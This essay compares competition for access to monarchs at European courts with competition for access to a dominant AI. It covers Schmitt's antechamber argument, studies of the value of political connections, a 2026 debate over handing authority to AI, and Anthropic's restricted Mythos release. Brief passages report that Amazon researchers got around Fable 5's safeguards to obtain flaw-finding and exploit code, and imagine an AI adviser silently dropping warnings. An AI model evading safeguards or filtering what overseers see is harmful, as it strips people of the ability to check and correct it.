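# Competition for access to a dominant AI: lessons from the politics of royal courts

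## What a royal court and a dominant AI have in common

When one person decides who gets land, office, money and mercy, the surest way to get any of them is to influence that person. Politics normally worked this way for most of recorded history. In *The Court as a Meeting Point*, which compares courts in Europe, Asia and parts of Africa, Duindam (2018) observed that most of the larger societies obeyed a single ruler, usually a man, who more often than not passed his position to a close relative. Large households grew around these rulers, full of people who competed to reach the ruler, keep rivals away from him and shape what he heard.

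Suppose one AI system became so much more capable than the rest that whoever directed it had a decisive advantage in business, war and government. Companies, ministries and private people would then have the same reason to get close to it, or to those who run it, as nobles at Versailles had to get close to the king. Historians know a good deal about competition for access at court, but hardly anyone has compared it with competition for access to AI, so most of the parallels are inferences from one field to the other. Some may turn out to be wrong, partly because an AI system can run in thousands of copies at once, whereas a king was one man who slept, aged and died.

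### The people around a ruler

A court is a ruler's household together with the officials, nobles and servants who gather around it. For Duindam, its defining feature is the constant overlap between domestic life and government. European courts had separate staffs for the chamber, the table and the stables, each under a high nobleman. The chamberlain watched over the ruler's bedroom. The steward managed the halls that housed receptions and government offices, and also served as a senior adviser. The marshal looked after horses and travel and represented the court's military side. The Chinese word *chao* reflects the same overlap, since it could mean the emperor's morning audience, his court or the whole dynasty.

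A courtier attends a royal court and seeks influence or reward there. Robert Dudley, earl of Leicester, was a courtier of Elizabeth I of England. *Courts, Courtiers, and Culture in Tudor England*, Mears's review of research on the period, reports the historian Simon Adams's suggestion that Dudley's wide following of clients may have done more for his standing than his closeness to the queen.

A gatekeeper decides who or what reaches the ruler. It can be a person, such as the chamberlain at the bedroom door, or an office that sorts petitions. Software that sorted petitions would also be a gatekeeper.

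A favourite is someone to whom a ruler gives exceptional trust and often much of the work of governing. In 1510, Henry VIII made his favourite Sir William Compton Groom of the Stool, the chief attendant in his private rooms. A faction is a group of allies at court who compete with other groups for favour and office. Under Henry's son Edward VI (reigned 1547 to 1553), the Reformation divided the court into rival religious factions.

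A dominant AI is a system, or a family of systems under one control, so much more capable than its rivals that no other actor can check it. No such system exists yet, but a hypothetical example is a model that could break into every other party's computers while no other party could break into the computers that run it. Controllers are the people who can decide what an AI system is trained to do, who may use it, and for what purposes. The chief executive of an AI company is normally a controller, and an official with the legal power to forbid a model's release would be another.

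### Three places an AI can occupy

The comparison with courts changes a great deal depending on where the AI stands in it.

1. In arrangement 1, people control the AI and are in the monarch's place. The managers of a company that owned a dominant AI would fit, and so would a small group that had used one to carry out a coup. Everyone else competes for the controllers' favour, or to replace them.
2. In arrangement 2, the AI makes the decisions and is itself in the monarch's place. An AI that set a country's budget, with no official able to reverse it, would fit. Competitors try to influence the system through its training, the rules its developers write for it and the information it receives.
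3. In arrangement 3, the AI advises a ruler or screens what reaches him, and is in the courtier's place. A president who read intelligence reports only in an AI's summaries would be living in this arrangement. The competition is then over who supplies the adviser and who instructs it.

One system can occupy two of these positions at once. For example, a company's managers could control a model while a head of government relies on it for advice.

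Court history probably applies best to arrangement 1, because the rulers there are still human beings with friends, grudges and limited time. Arrangement 3 keeps the human ruler but replaces the courtier with an AI, which has no family to enrich and no desire for a title, though somebody may have trained it to serve their own interests. Arrangement 2 is the furthest from anything historians have studied. Courtiers exploited a king's vanity, fear and need for company. An AI ruler may have none of these weaknesses, although it may well have others that no king had.

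### How much an absolute monarch controlled

No parliament, judge or nobleman had the legal right to overrule an absolute monarch, but the law remained in force. Samuel Finer, whose *History of Government* Duindam discusses, put Europe's absolute monarchies in the same class as the Asian "palace polities", where one person makes the decisions under the influence of servants and consorts. But Finer thought European kings differed from Asian ones because they governed under the rule of law and alongside institutions that stood between the crown and its subjects. Duindam doubts that the contrast was so sharp. Chinese officials faced the threat of severe punishment and treated the emperor with great deference, yet as a group they dominated the government.

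Everywhere, rulers' power in practice differed from their power in law. Duindam describes the ruler as "always at the centre, but not necessarily in control". The founder of a dynasty, such as the first Ming emperor Zhu Yuanzhang, had to be formidable to fight and scheme his way to the throne, but his descendants inherited it. Fixed rules of succession spared a country civil wars but sometimes crowned a weak ruler, and even strong rulers were vulnerable when they were very young or very old. Many kings left ruling to their advisers and servants. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz portrayed the kings of nineteenth-century Bali as silent ritual figures amid other people's struggles. Duindam thinks Geertz may have exaggerated, but finds the picture a useful corrective to the habit of overstating royal power. Historians can't determine who actually ruled from official records, because courts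 produced them to present an ideal.

Historians took a long time to look behind that ideal. Duindam (2023) recounts in *Early Modern Questions About the Post-Revolutionary Court* that around 1900 they wrote mostly about specialised institutions of government and the assemblies that limited kings, since these seemed to lead to the modern state. Until the 1970s they left the court largely to art historians and royal biographers. The sociologist Norbert Elias changed this with *The Court Society*, a study of Louis XIV's France written as a thesis in 1933 and published in 1969. He argued that a king could use court life to tame his nobles, partly by playing rivals off against one another, and he gave academic standing to a subject associated with gossip. His account has not held up well among specialists. Few hereditary kings had the skill it requires. Elias also held that closeness to the king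 determined rank, yet that the household officers closest to him had no political power, which is hard to believe of people who could let others in or keep them out. Historians of Tudor England disagreed about which institutions mattered most. Geoffrey Elton located politics in public bodies such as parliament and the privy council, the monarch's formal council of advisers. His student David Starkey argued from 1973 onward that the privy chamber, the staff of Henry VIII's private rooms, mattered more. They debated this in the *Historical Journal* in 1988. In Mears's reading, Starkey was right about the importance of access and intimacy but claimed too much for the chamber. The papers that its principal gentlemen got the king to sign were bills and petitions, not major policy decisions, and under Elizabeth the chamber had no significant political role. Duindam then compared courts across Eurasia.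 He found an inner household and outer bodies of advisers in Asia as well as in Europe, and concluded that no single formula describes the balance of power at court.

These historians' findings about courts suggest some caution in judging who controls a dominant AI. In arrangement 1, legal ownership of the AI or possession of its passwords would not by itself show who was making the decisions. The people who built the system might understand it well and direct it firmly, while their successors could end up depending on engineers, advisers or the AI itself. If Henry VIII's gentlemen could get his signature on a petition without steering his policy, someone who can get small favours from an AI's controllers may have no say in what the AI is for.

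In arrangement 2, the weak points of hereditary rule mostly disappear, because an AI has no childhood or old age. The closest equivalent to a succession would be replacing one version of the model with the next. Whoever trains the next version would have more influence over it than any royal tutor had over an heir.

### No AI is dominant yet

As of December 2026 no AI meets the definition of a dominant one. Several companies have frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and their published scores are close. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later models from three companies had passed it. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points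 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is next at about 62, five points above its predecessor, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

The ranking also depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and a preliminary robotics test (79 to 75). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. A model that one rival beats in science and another nearly matches in everything else seems less dominant than an absolute ruler.

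Open-weight models are a further check. Anyone can download and run them, so no gatekeeper can withhold them after their release. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on 3 December by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The size of the gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis moved in October to a new version of its index, which gives most weight to private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew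 from 3 points to 12.

These figures cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leading company's true lead could be larger than outsiders can measure. A three-point lead in test scores also does not put a company beyond all checks, because a government with police, judges and control of the electricity supply can still stop it. It is harder to say whether a three-month lead would stay small, since a company that used its best model to build the next one might widen it.

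### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, people who run AI companies argued publicly about arrangement 2, in which the AI takes the monarch's place. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human intelligence. They believed humanity will hand authority over to such systems, and in many cases should.

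The argument for handing control to an AI depends on a doubtful step from self-driving cars to government. Once software is measurably safer than human drivers, the argument goes, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Likewise, once an AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and crashes can be counted, but there is no agreed measure of how a society should divide its wealth.

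Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Monarchs distributed rewards in much the same way. People came to court in large part for offices, perks and honours that all came from a single source, and an AI that handed out incomes would give everyone a reason to study what it rewarded. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

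Leaders of Anthropic's rivals rejected the idea of a handover to AI, without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

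Amodei responded the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will and writing that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He made the comparison with autocracy himself, arguing that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He said the report confused an AI that governs society with an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Castro wrote that Axios stood by its report.

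Royal courts give some reason to doubt that Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks would last, though it is sound in principle, because kings who left more and more business to their advisers remained on the throne but no longer governed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a modern version of this, in which people no longer understand the finance, politics and science that shape their lives. A cabinet in that position could go on signing whatever its AI adviser drafted, which would turn arrangement 3 into arrangement 2 without a vote.

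## How access to a monarch was controlled and what it was worth

Suppose that in 1530 a Norfolk gentleman wanted Henry VIII to lease him a royal manor. The porters at the palace gate, who worked for the lord steward, could turn him away. If they let him in, he crossed a guard chamber full of the king's yeomen and came to the presence chamber, the room with the throne, where the lord chamberlain's ushers watched the door. Many people competed to get even this far.

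The next door led to the privy chamber, where he would almost certainly have to stop. The Eltham Ordinances, Henry's household rules of 1526, allowed in only the chamber's own staff and people the king sent for. The staff were six gentlemen, two ushers, four grooms, a barber and a page. The six gentlemen had to be ready by seven in the morning to dress the king, and the ushers and grooms could not touch him without his permission. All of them had to keep quiet about what they saw and heard, and when the king went out without them, they were not supposed to ask where he was.

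So the man from Norfolk needed a friend among the six, who could carry his petition in, wait until the king was in a good mood and bring it back signed. Starkey argued that these men became important because Henry gave the posts to his favourites, who then also took on financial, diplomatic and military work. Elton replied that the chamber had no income of its own and that the money it handled went mainly on the king's buildings and on war. As Mears recounts, Starkey admitted that he had exaggerated the staff's role as royal messengers but stood by the rest of his argument.

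Controlling access to a king probably mattered most when he was a child. Under Edward VI, Sir John Gates used his post in the privy chamber to control access to the boy on behalf of the duke of Northumberland. Another attendant, John Fowler, took bribes to keep Edward in touch with his ambitious uncle, Thomas Seymour.

### Keys and doorkeepers at the French court

At Versailles under Louis XIV, the captain of the guard and an officer called the Grand Prévôt regulated movement inside the palace. An usher stood at the door of the king's chamber. According to Spangler's *Holders of the Keys*, the four First Gentlemen of the Chamber took turns serving for a year, and the one on duty told the ushers whom to admit and in what order. Before each quarter, he reminded them to keep strangers out. He also forbade the chamber's staff to hand the king personal requests, which closed off the route the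 man from Norfolk would have used.

The Grand Chamberlain outranked the First Gentlemen but had much less to do. In the Middle Ages he slept at the foot of the king's bed and kept the keys to the treasury. In 1545 the crown created the post of First Gentleman, and the new officers took over most of the work. The Grand Chamberlain kept the right to hand the king his shirt in the morning, unless a prince of the royal blood was there to do it. Later Grand Chamberlains still had crossed keys on their coats of arms, but the first valets looked after the real keys. Even experts at the time could not say exactly how duties were divided between the Grand Chamberlain and the First Gentlemen. A 1722 handbook to the court included a disclaimer in case anything in it about the two posts set off a formal dispute.

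A petitioner might have more success when the king was outdoors. The Grand Equerry, who ran the royal stables, accompanied the king whenever he went hunting or to war. Louis de Lorraine, comte d'Armagnac, held the post for most of Louis XIV's reign and used his time with the king to get pensions, offices and army commissions for his clients. In 1713 he asked for a favour for his daughter, and the king granted it "in an instant".

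French kings gradually gave up much of their freedom to appoint and dismiss their gatekeepers. They promised posts in advance to the holders' sons. They also issued guarantees that fixed how much money a family would receive if the king gave its post to someone else. In 1717 the regent raised Armagnac's guarantee to a million livres, and the duke of Saint-Simon, who wanted the post, complained that this made it hereditary. The danger of losing this freedom was already clear in the sixteenth century, when three dukes from the Guise family and its close relations held three of the eight great offices of the crown. Henri III felt so constrained that he had the duke of Guise and his brother murdered in December 1588.

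Louis XIV dealt with the problem less violently, by leaving his officers' duties vague and letting them quarrel. He could still punish them. In 1684 he sent the Grand Chamberlain's son away from court for bad manners. According to Saint-Simon, the young man had forgotten to take off his gloves before handing the king his shirt, and their fringes had hit the king in the face.

Spangler mainly argues that historians have focused too much on who controlled access to the king's bedroom. The Grand Equerry, for example, chose the pages of the royal stables, young nobles who learned riding, dancing, manners and soldiering at Versailles and went hunting with the king. For a country family without relatives at court, this was the best way to gain a place there. Each boy had to prove that his family had been noble since before 1400, and the genealogist who checked the proof worked under the Grand Equerry.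 Spangler assumes that the Grand Equerry could influence the genealogist's decisions, which is plausible, though he cites no case of it. In the eighteenth century, around 150 nobles at a time trained this way. By choosing them, the Grand Equerry influenced who would be near the king decades later. Spangler also wonders whether the king lost touch with reality once everyone around him had passed through the same few departments.

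If people controlled a dominant AI, as in arrangement 1, they too would need others to manage access to them. Secretaries would keep their diaries, lawyers would decide which requests deserved an answer, and somebody would hire the engineers. The French case suggests that outsiders should find out who draws up the list of people to admit, whatever that person's job title, and whether the controllers could still fire them.

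### Arlington and the king's letters

People who could not see a monarch in person could write, but someone controlled the letters too. Henry Bennet, earl of Arlington, controlled first written access to Charles II of England and then access in person. As chief secretary of state from 1662, he handled most of the written access to the king. He then moved to the less laborious post of lord chamberlain, in September 1674 according to the Database of Court Officers, and regulated who could see the king. His control over letters may have been more discreet, because a man whose letter lay at the bottom of a pile might blame the king for ignoring it, while a nobleman turned away by an usher would know he had been refused entry.

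Arlington, who had known the courts of Charles I at Oxford and Philip IV in Madrid, thought that access to the king should go with social prominence. But Charles II treated it as a political tool, to give or refuse as he wished, especially in the 1680s. The historian Brian Weiser, whose book is discussed in Reviews in History, finds that Charles tried to be "everybody's king" at some points in his reign and admitted only the politically sound at others.

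The disagreement made little practical difference until Arlington himself could not enter the king's bedchamber. He petitioned for redress, and the privy council investigated. The lord chamberlain had authority over much of the palace, but the bedchamber had its own staff. Each week a different gentleman guarded the way to the king's bedroom and closet (British History Online, *Gentlemen of the Bedchamber 1660–1702, 1714–1837*). Their chief, the groom of the stole, carried a key that supposedly opened every door in every royal palace. The key often appears in portraits of the holders, according to British History Online's *The bedchamber*.

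An AI that sorted and summarised a president's mail, as in arrangement 3, would do the first of Arlington's jobs. It could leave out a warning without the president or the sender finding out. Whoever set its rules for what counts as important would have some of Arlington's influence, perhaps without meeting the president.

### Carl Schmitt's argument about the antechamber

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that every ruler ends up with people like Arlington at the door. He made the case in 1954 in a dialogue between himself and a young man, available in Russian as Schmitt (2007), *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* ("a conversation about power and about access to the ruler"). The argument has six steps:

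1. Every ruler has a human body and mind. He gets tired, falls ill and grows old, and he can take in only a few drops of the sea of true and false reports around him.
2. He therefore depends on advisers, even if his power is absolute in law.
3. Anyone who informs or advises him has a share in his power, whether that person is a minister or a valet.
4. An antechamber of indirect influence therefore forms around every seat of power, with a "corridor" that leads to the ruler's ear. Good laws can prevent many abuses, but no law can get rid of the antechamber.
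5. The more power gathers in one person or small group, the more fiercely and quietly people fight to control the corridor.
6. The ruler becomes isolated, because he can now reach only the people who indirectly control him.

Schmitt thought that a ruler could not escape dependence on his informants by finding new ones, since he would come to depend on those too. One of his examples is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who supposedly became so suspicious in old age that he spoke openly only to his valet Fredersdorf. That can't be right, because Fredersdorf died in 1758, when Frederick was in his forties and had 28 years left to reign.

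Schmitt's better example is Otto von Bismarck, who resigned as German chancellor in March 1890. Bismarck and the young emperor Wilhelm II disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt thought the central issue in the resignation letter was access. Bismarck wanted to be free to receive anyone he liked, yet he did not accept that the emperor could hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was in the room. Schmitt also discusses Friedrich Schiller's play *Don Carlos*, in which Philip II of Spain orders his servants to admit the Marquis of Posa at any time. The duke of Alba and the king's confessor, who had controlled access to the king, realise that their time is over, but Posa is shot soon afterwards.

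Schmitt had personal reasons for writing about advisers. He joined the Nazi party in 1933, and in 1934 he defended in print the killings Hitler had ordered that summer. After the war the Americans interrogated him at Nuremberg. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, connects the dialogue with those interrogations and reads it partly as a defence, in which Schmitt presents himself as an intellectual who never had access to power. He tells the young man in the dialogue that he belongs to the powerless. The dialogue names Stalin and Roosevelt as examples of men with monstrous power, but it never mentions Hitler or National Socialism. The omission is striking because Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, was one of the most notorious gatekeepers in modern history.

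Schmitt's motives don't make the argument wrong. The first four steps fit the English and French courts fairly well, and they don't require the ruler to be weak or stupid. Step 5 is harder to accept, because it compares amounts of power but he supports it only with stories. For an AI in the monarch's place (arrangement 2), step 1 would mostly fail, since software doesn't sleep and could read every report. Step 2 would partly hold, because the AI would still depend on people or other machines to report what it could not observe.

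### The value of closeness to power

Economists have since measured something close to what Schmitt described. Share prices are a better guide than profits to the value of a political connection, provided that something threatens the connection without threatening the rest of the business. Profits can understate that value because a company may spend everything it gains from the connection on keeping its patron happy.

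Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) used rumours about President Suharto's health to estimate what political connections were worth to Indonesian firms. Suharto had dominated the country's politics for three decades, and between 1995 and 1997 these rumours repeatedly alarmed investors on the Jakarta stock exchange. The study covered six such episodes and 79 listed firms, all belonging to Indonesia's 25 largest business groups. A consulting firm had rated each group's dependence on political connections from 1 to 5, giving the companies of Suharto's children a 5. In all six episodes, the more dependent a firm was, the more its shares tended to fall.

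Fisman then combined the episodes in one equation:

*R* = *a* + *b*·*P* + *c*·*M* + *d*·(*M* × *P*)

*R* is the percentage change in a firm's share price, and *P* is its dependence on Suharto, rescaled to run from 0 to 4. *M* is the change in the whole Jakarta market after he subtracted the part that other Asian markets could explain. He used *M* to judge how seriously investors took the rumour. The important number, *d*, was 0.28, so for every 1% the market fell, a firm's shares fell about another 0.28 percentage points for each extra point of dependence.

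The rumours only made Suharto's departure seem more likely, so the changes in share prices do not show the full value of the connection. To estimate it, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have dropped if Suharto had died suddenly. The most common answer was 20%. Putting that figure into the equation gives a loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each point of dependence, or 23 points between the most and least dependent firms.

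The six falls in share prices are good evidence that investors valued the connection, but the 23-point figure is much less reliable. It rests on the bankers' guess and extrapolates far beyond the data. The dependence ratings were also the consultants' opinions. Fisman ruled out the possibility that dependent firms simply react more to any bad news, because they did no worse than other firms when Indonesia let its currency float in August 1997. Suharto's fall in May 1998 can't provide a clear test, because it came amid riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue package, and his successor was an old ally.

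In *All the president's friends*, Brown and Huang (2020) studied access in a democracy by matching White House visitor logs for 2009 to 2015 against the names of top executives at 1,500 large American companies. They found 2,401 meetings between these executives and federal officials. About 11% of the companies had a meeting in a given year, but these were mostly the larger ones and made up about 40% of the sample's total stock market value. Companies were more likely to have a meeting if they had given more to Barack Obama's campaigns or spent more on lobbying.

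The visiting company's shares gained about 0.38% more than expected from the day before a meeting to ten days after it. The excess gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent, and 0.27% for the others. Brown and Huang also compared the visiting companies with similar companies without access, before and after the meetings. They found that the visiting companies won more government contracts and received more favourable treatment from regulators after their meetings.

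Executives might ask for a meeting just when good news is on its way, which would make the visit look more valuable than it was. An earlier version of the study, summarised in the Cato Institute's *All the President's Friends*, gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that cancelled visits had no significant effect on share prices. In the three days after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, shares in companies with access to Obama's White House did about 0.70% worse than shares in otherwise similar companies. That fits a loss of access, although investors may also have expected Trump's policies to hurt the kinds of companies that had got on well with Obama. The earlier version also estimated that profits from extra contracts explained only about 11% of the gain around a visit.

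These studies give some support to step 5 of Schmitt's argument. A connection to a single American senator seems to be worth little. Fisman cites Brian Roberts's study of Senator Henry Jackson's unexpected death, which found that shares of companies with ties to him fell only slightly. Access to a president was worth somewhat more, and dependence on an autocrat may have been worth nearly a quarter of a company's value. But the figures measure different things. The Indonesian figure is based on the assumption that the ruler dies, and it compares companies at opposite ends of a scale of dependence, while American executives who lost access to Obama's White House could start courting Trump's. If the pattern extended to AI, access to the controllers of a dominant system might be worth more than any of these, since there would be no rival to turn to.

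Brown and Huang could do their research only because the Obama administration released its visitor logs. International Business Times' *Who's Visiting the White House* reported that the first Trump administration ended this practice. Outsiders could measure the value of access to an AI's controllers in the same way only if the controllers disclosed who visited them.

### Whether access gave influence

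Historians have counted royal grants, which gives some indication of what access to a monarch was worth. When James VI of Scotland also became king of England in 1603, he created a new Bedchamber and filled it with Scots. *Anglo-Scottish Union and the Court of James I, 1603–1625* (Cuddy, 1989) cites Lawrence Stone's figures on who received the crown's gifts in the period Stone studied. Twenty-nine people received 75% of the gifts, and ten of them were gentlemen of James's Bedchamber. The top nine recipients got 45% of the total, and six of them belonged to the Bedchamber.

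Access may not have made these men rich, since James chose people he liked for his Bedchamber and would probably have been generous to them anyway. Their large incomes also don't show that they influenced what the government did. Cuddy believed they had real political power. His Oxford thesis, *The King's Chambers*, describes the Bedchamber as "a central directing force in Jacobean politics". He argued that in the second half of the reign James withdrew from English politics behind his Bedchamber and his favourites, the earl of Somerset and then the duke of Buckingham.

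A Cambridge thesis, *Court politics and the kingship of James VI & I*, disputes earlier historians' portrayal of James as a listless, informal king whose companions could easily talk him into serving their private interests. It covers the years from about 1615 to 1622, when Buckingham was rising and James was supposedly at his most passive. The thesis re-examines petitions, the process for getting the king's signature, and episodes in which physical access was said to have been decisive. It concludes that James ruled actively but failed by his own standards, and that his critics had grounds for calling his rule tyrannical. If this is right, James himself deserved some of the blame that went to the people around him.

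The two views are easier to reconcile if James's gentlemen, like Henry VIII's, could win favours from the king without steering his policy. The Bedchamber was also useful to James. Its Scottish members kept him in touch with landowners on the Scottish border, who helped him suppress crime there and sent information to London.

Under Elizabeth I, access to the monarch brought less influence over policy. Women made up most of her privy chamber, and they saw her more than almost any minister did. But Elizabeth would not allow political debate there, and the attitudes of the time kept women out of diplomatic, military and administrative posts. Her attendants could still obtain favours for people, in what Mears calls a "free market economy". In France, a title might bring no access at all. Voltaire became a gentleman of the king's chamber in 1744, although Louis XV despised him and he was often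 in exile.

In *Access at the Court of the Austrian Habsburg Dynasty*, Hengerer (2016) asks whether access there was "a highway from presence to politics", and there are reasons to doubt it. Strict rules governed how far each visitor could go, and people took a nobleman's right of access as a sign of his standing at court and in his home province (The World of the Habsburgs, *The Emperor and his Court*). This suggests that access was often a result of power rather than its source. The title of chamberlain marked a man as a member of the highest aristocracy, yet most holders did not have to live at court, and only six had to be there at a time (The World of the Habsburgs, *Honorary services at Court*). Hengerer has also noted that historians have long described the Habsburg monarchy as a "dyarchy", in which the ruler and the nobility governed together. In such a system, a great landowner had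 power even if he stayed at home.

A dominant AI might separate access from influence even more sharply. A king could hear a few petitions a day, but a system running in thousands of copies could talk to everyone in a country at once. An ordinary user would have more of its attention than most dukes had from Louis XIV, but no say in how it treated anyone else. People seeking power would compete for the right to give it instructions that other users could not override.

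## The contest for access to the most capable AI models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to sell to everyone. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it could help criminals break into a bank's systems as well as help the bank repair them. Anthropic therefore chose who could use it. Over the next eight months, companies, banks and government departments tried to get access, and the US government tried to control who received it.

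Other companies were only months behind Mythos, so it was not a dominant AI. But Anthropic's managers were in the monarch's position, as in arrangement 1, and everyone else had to ask them for access. The episode is probably the best available example of how a contest for access goes while the leading AI still has rivals.

### The first list

Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the chip maker Broadcom and the network equipment maker Cisco. Two more, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, sell security products. The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access,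 for a total of about 50. Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million of free use.

At this point Anthropic alone decided who could join Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the programme was by invitation only, although people who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. Anthropic explained at length why it was restricting the model but said little about how it had chosen among the many organisations that run important software. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work.

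According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement.

### Requests from banks and government departments

JPMorganChase was on the list from the start, and other banks soon wanted to join it. On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get Mythos within about a week. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quotes her as saying that British chief executives had been in touch. They had good reason to hurry, because if criminals obtained a similar model, banks that had already searched their own systems for flaws would be much safer than the rest.

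The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The declaration barred the company from Pentagon contracts but not from the rest of the government. American government departments asked the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, whether they could use Mythos, and it replied that it was looking into the matter. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* explains that the Department of Energy, which helps protect the electricity grid, and the Treasury, which helps protect the financial system, could use the model to help find out where companies and local governments were vulnerable. One official told Axios that every department except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, already had Mythos.

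Another official complained that Anthropic was successfully using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". That seems a fair description of what happened. In April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Amodei. The White House also began to draft an order that would let departments get around the Pentagon's designation, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had something the departments wanted, and the White House could offer the company a way off the blacklist. Both sides could have understood this without making an explicit bargain.

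### The White House's objection to 70 more names

By the end of April Anthropic wanted to expand the list from about 50 organisations to 120. An unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed this because more users meant more risk of misuse, and because Anthropic had too little computing power to add them all without giving the federal government worse service.

Anthropic denied the second point. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* quotes a spokesperson's statement that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new members with the government. If the official was right, the White House was behaving like a courtier who already sees the king every day and would rather he saw fewer other people. The first point is harder to dismiss, because every additional organisation is another place where someone could steal or abuse access.

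OpenAI had meanwhile offered much wider access. On 23 April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, to thousands of people and organisations it had vetted. The model was worse than Mythos at finding flaws, but The Next Web suggests that OpenAI's approach gave the administration an alternative to Anthropic's.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks before the expansion, so officials may have changed their minds. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explained for the first time how the company chose partners. A successful attack on each new partner's software could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner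 also had to meet the company's security requirements. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications.

These criteria favoured large organisations. A small town's water company would probably not qualify, though the firm that wrote its control software might.

Hours after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed what CyberScoop called a "scaled-back" executive order on AI security. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the order as a voluntary arrangement in which developers could offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The government relied on voluntary cooperation for ten days.

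### The shutdown of June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems monitored its conversations and sent suspicious requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. By then organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the earlier preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

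Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls.

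The letter did not describe the danger in any detail, as Anthropic complained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

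Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but rivals and officials could check it. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

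Anthropic did not explain how the report reached the government. The finding that led to access being cut off came from Amazon, which already had access as one of the original Glasswing partners and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

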